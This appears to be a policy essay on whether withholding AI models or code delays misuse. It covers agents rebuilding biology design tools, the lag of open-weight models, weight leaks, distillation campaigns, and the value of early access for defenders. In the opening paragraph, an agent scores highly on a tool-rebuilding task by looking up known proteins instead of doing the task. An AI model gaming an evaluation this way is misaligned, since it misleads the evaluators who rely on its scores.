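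The agents had much less success with RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores by looking up known proteins instead of training a model to design new ones. Almost all of Claude's best designs lacked sheets, a common structural element that appeared in 98 of the original tool's 100 designs. The short time limit may partly explain this failure, since the tool's published training code also scored 0% after 12 hours.

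The successes are also limited as evidence. The molecule tool was scored only on whether its output was chemically valid, not on whether the molecules would be useful, and it was hard to score badly. ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, and the agents may have remembered some of its code. An automated check found clear or possible signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts. So the study doesn't establish that an agent could rebuild a complete and unfamiliar tool from its description.

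The result does weaken the case for withholding code while publishing everything else. Withholding most of the paper would not have helped much either, since agents given only the abstract averaged 84.5% on ProteinMPNN, compared with 92.2% for agents given the whole paper. The most important thing the researchers supplied was the training data, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that controls on data deserve more study. Bloomfield and colleagues' plan to restrict the most sensitive virus data would help, because an agent that can write the training code still needs data to train on. A stricter test could use tools that appeared after the agents' training ended and make the agents find the data themselves.

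### How long one developer can keep an ability scarce

For general-purpose models, the best guide to how long one developer's restraint might delay misuse is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In December 2025, UK AISI put the gap at four to eight months and said it had narrowed over the previous two years. Its later estimate for cybersecurity was similar, at four to seven months. If a leading developer keeps a model closed, people who want to misuse its abilities may have to wait about half a year for an open model to match it.

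The wait can be shorter if somebody takes or copies the ability from the developer. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Selling access to a closed model also gives competitors some opportunity to copy its abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Anthropic reported an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" of this kind, the only misuse in its September report that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

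Restraint also achieves less when the developer isn't ahead. After Moonshot removed security data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a rival open model scored higher on its hacking test, so an attacker could download that stronger model instead. The developer with the most capable model has the most influence over when an ability first becomes available, and each later developer has less.

But people don't always switch to the best alternative. The criminals in Anthropic's report used Claude even though Anthropic monitors its users and capable open models were free to download. Perhaps they found Claude more convenient or better at the work. We can't tell how many others had already switched, because Anthropic would not have seen them. Still, these cases suggest that restricting one popular model can hinder some people even when substitutes exist.

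### What a delay is worth

If restraint only postpones an ability, the value of the delay depends on what people do in the meantime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model would enable 10 successful attacks a month on hospitals, which need eight months to repair the flaws it can find. If the developer publishes the model today, hospitals will suffer 80 attacks before they finish the repairs. If the developer waits five months and the hospitals start work immediately, they will be exposed for only three months and suffer 30 attacks, 50 fewer than without the delay.

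If the hospitals don't start until the model is public, the same delay only postpones the 80 attacks by five months. A delay is therefore much more useful if the developer gives defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, than if it keeps the model to itself. However, large organisations are more likely to get early access than a small hospital or the volunteers who maintain free software.

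Some evidence suggests that defenders can use the time. CSIS reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software but produced only 11 patches. The evidence from biology is less encouraging. CSIS says that a revised US government framework for screening orders of synthetic genetic material, due in August 2025, remained unfinished a year later. A few more months without a dangerous model would have made little difference to that defence.

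Delay can also give researchers time to find out how dangerous a model is. METR's account of the laboratory trial proposes running such trials about every six months. A developer could release a closed model between trials and tighten its safeguards if the next result was worrying. That plan doesn't work for open weights, because the result might arrive after the weights are published. The same account recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since recent biological classifiers probably took months to develop.

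Six months would be enough to repeat an eight-week trial with an experienced team, but not to design one from the beginning. So a delay is more useful for learning about a danger if researchers have already prepared their tests.

Researchers could check whether delay works in cybersecurity. Anthropic gave some organisations access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, and in November Kimi K3.1 Pro made similar hacking ability available to everyone. If the delay helped, the organisations with early access should have fixed more of their security flaws by November than comparable organisations without it, and should suffer fewer successful attacks afterwards. If both groups do equally badly, the delay probably did little more than postpone the attacks.

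The comparison would be imperfect, because organisations that get early access probably already have better security. For a future model, a developer could avoid this problem by choosing at random which of its approved applicants get access first. The developer would then have to publish how many flaws each group repaired and how many it left unfixed.
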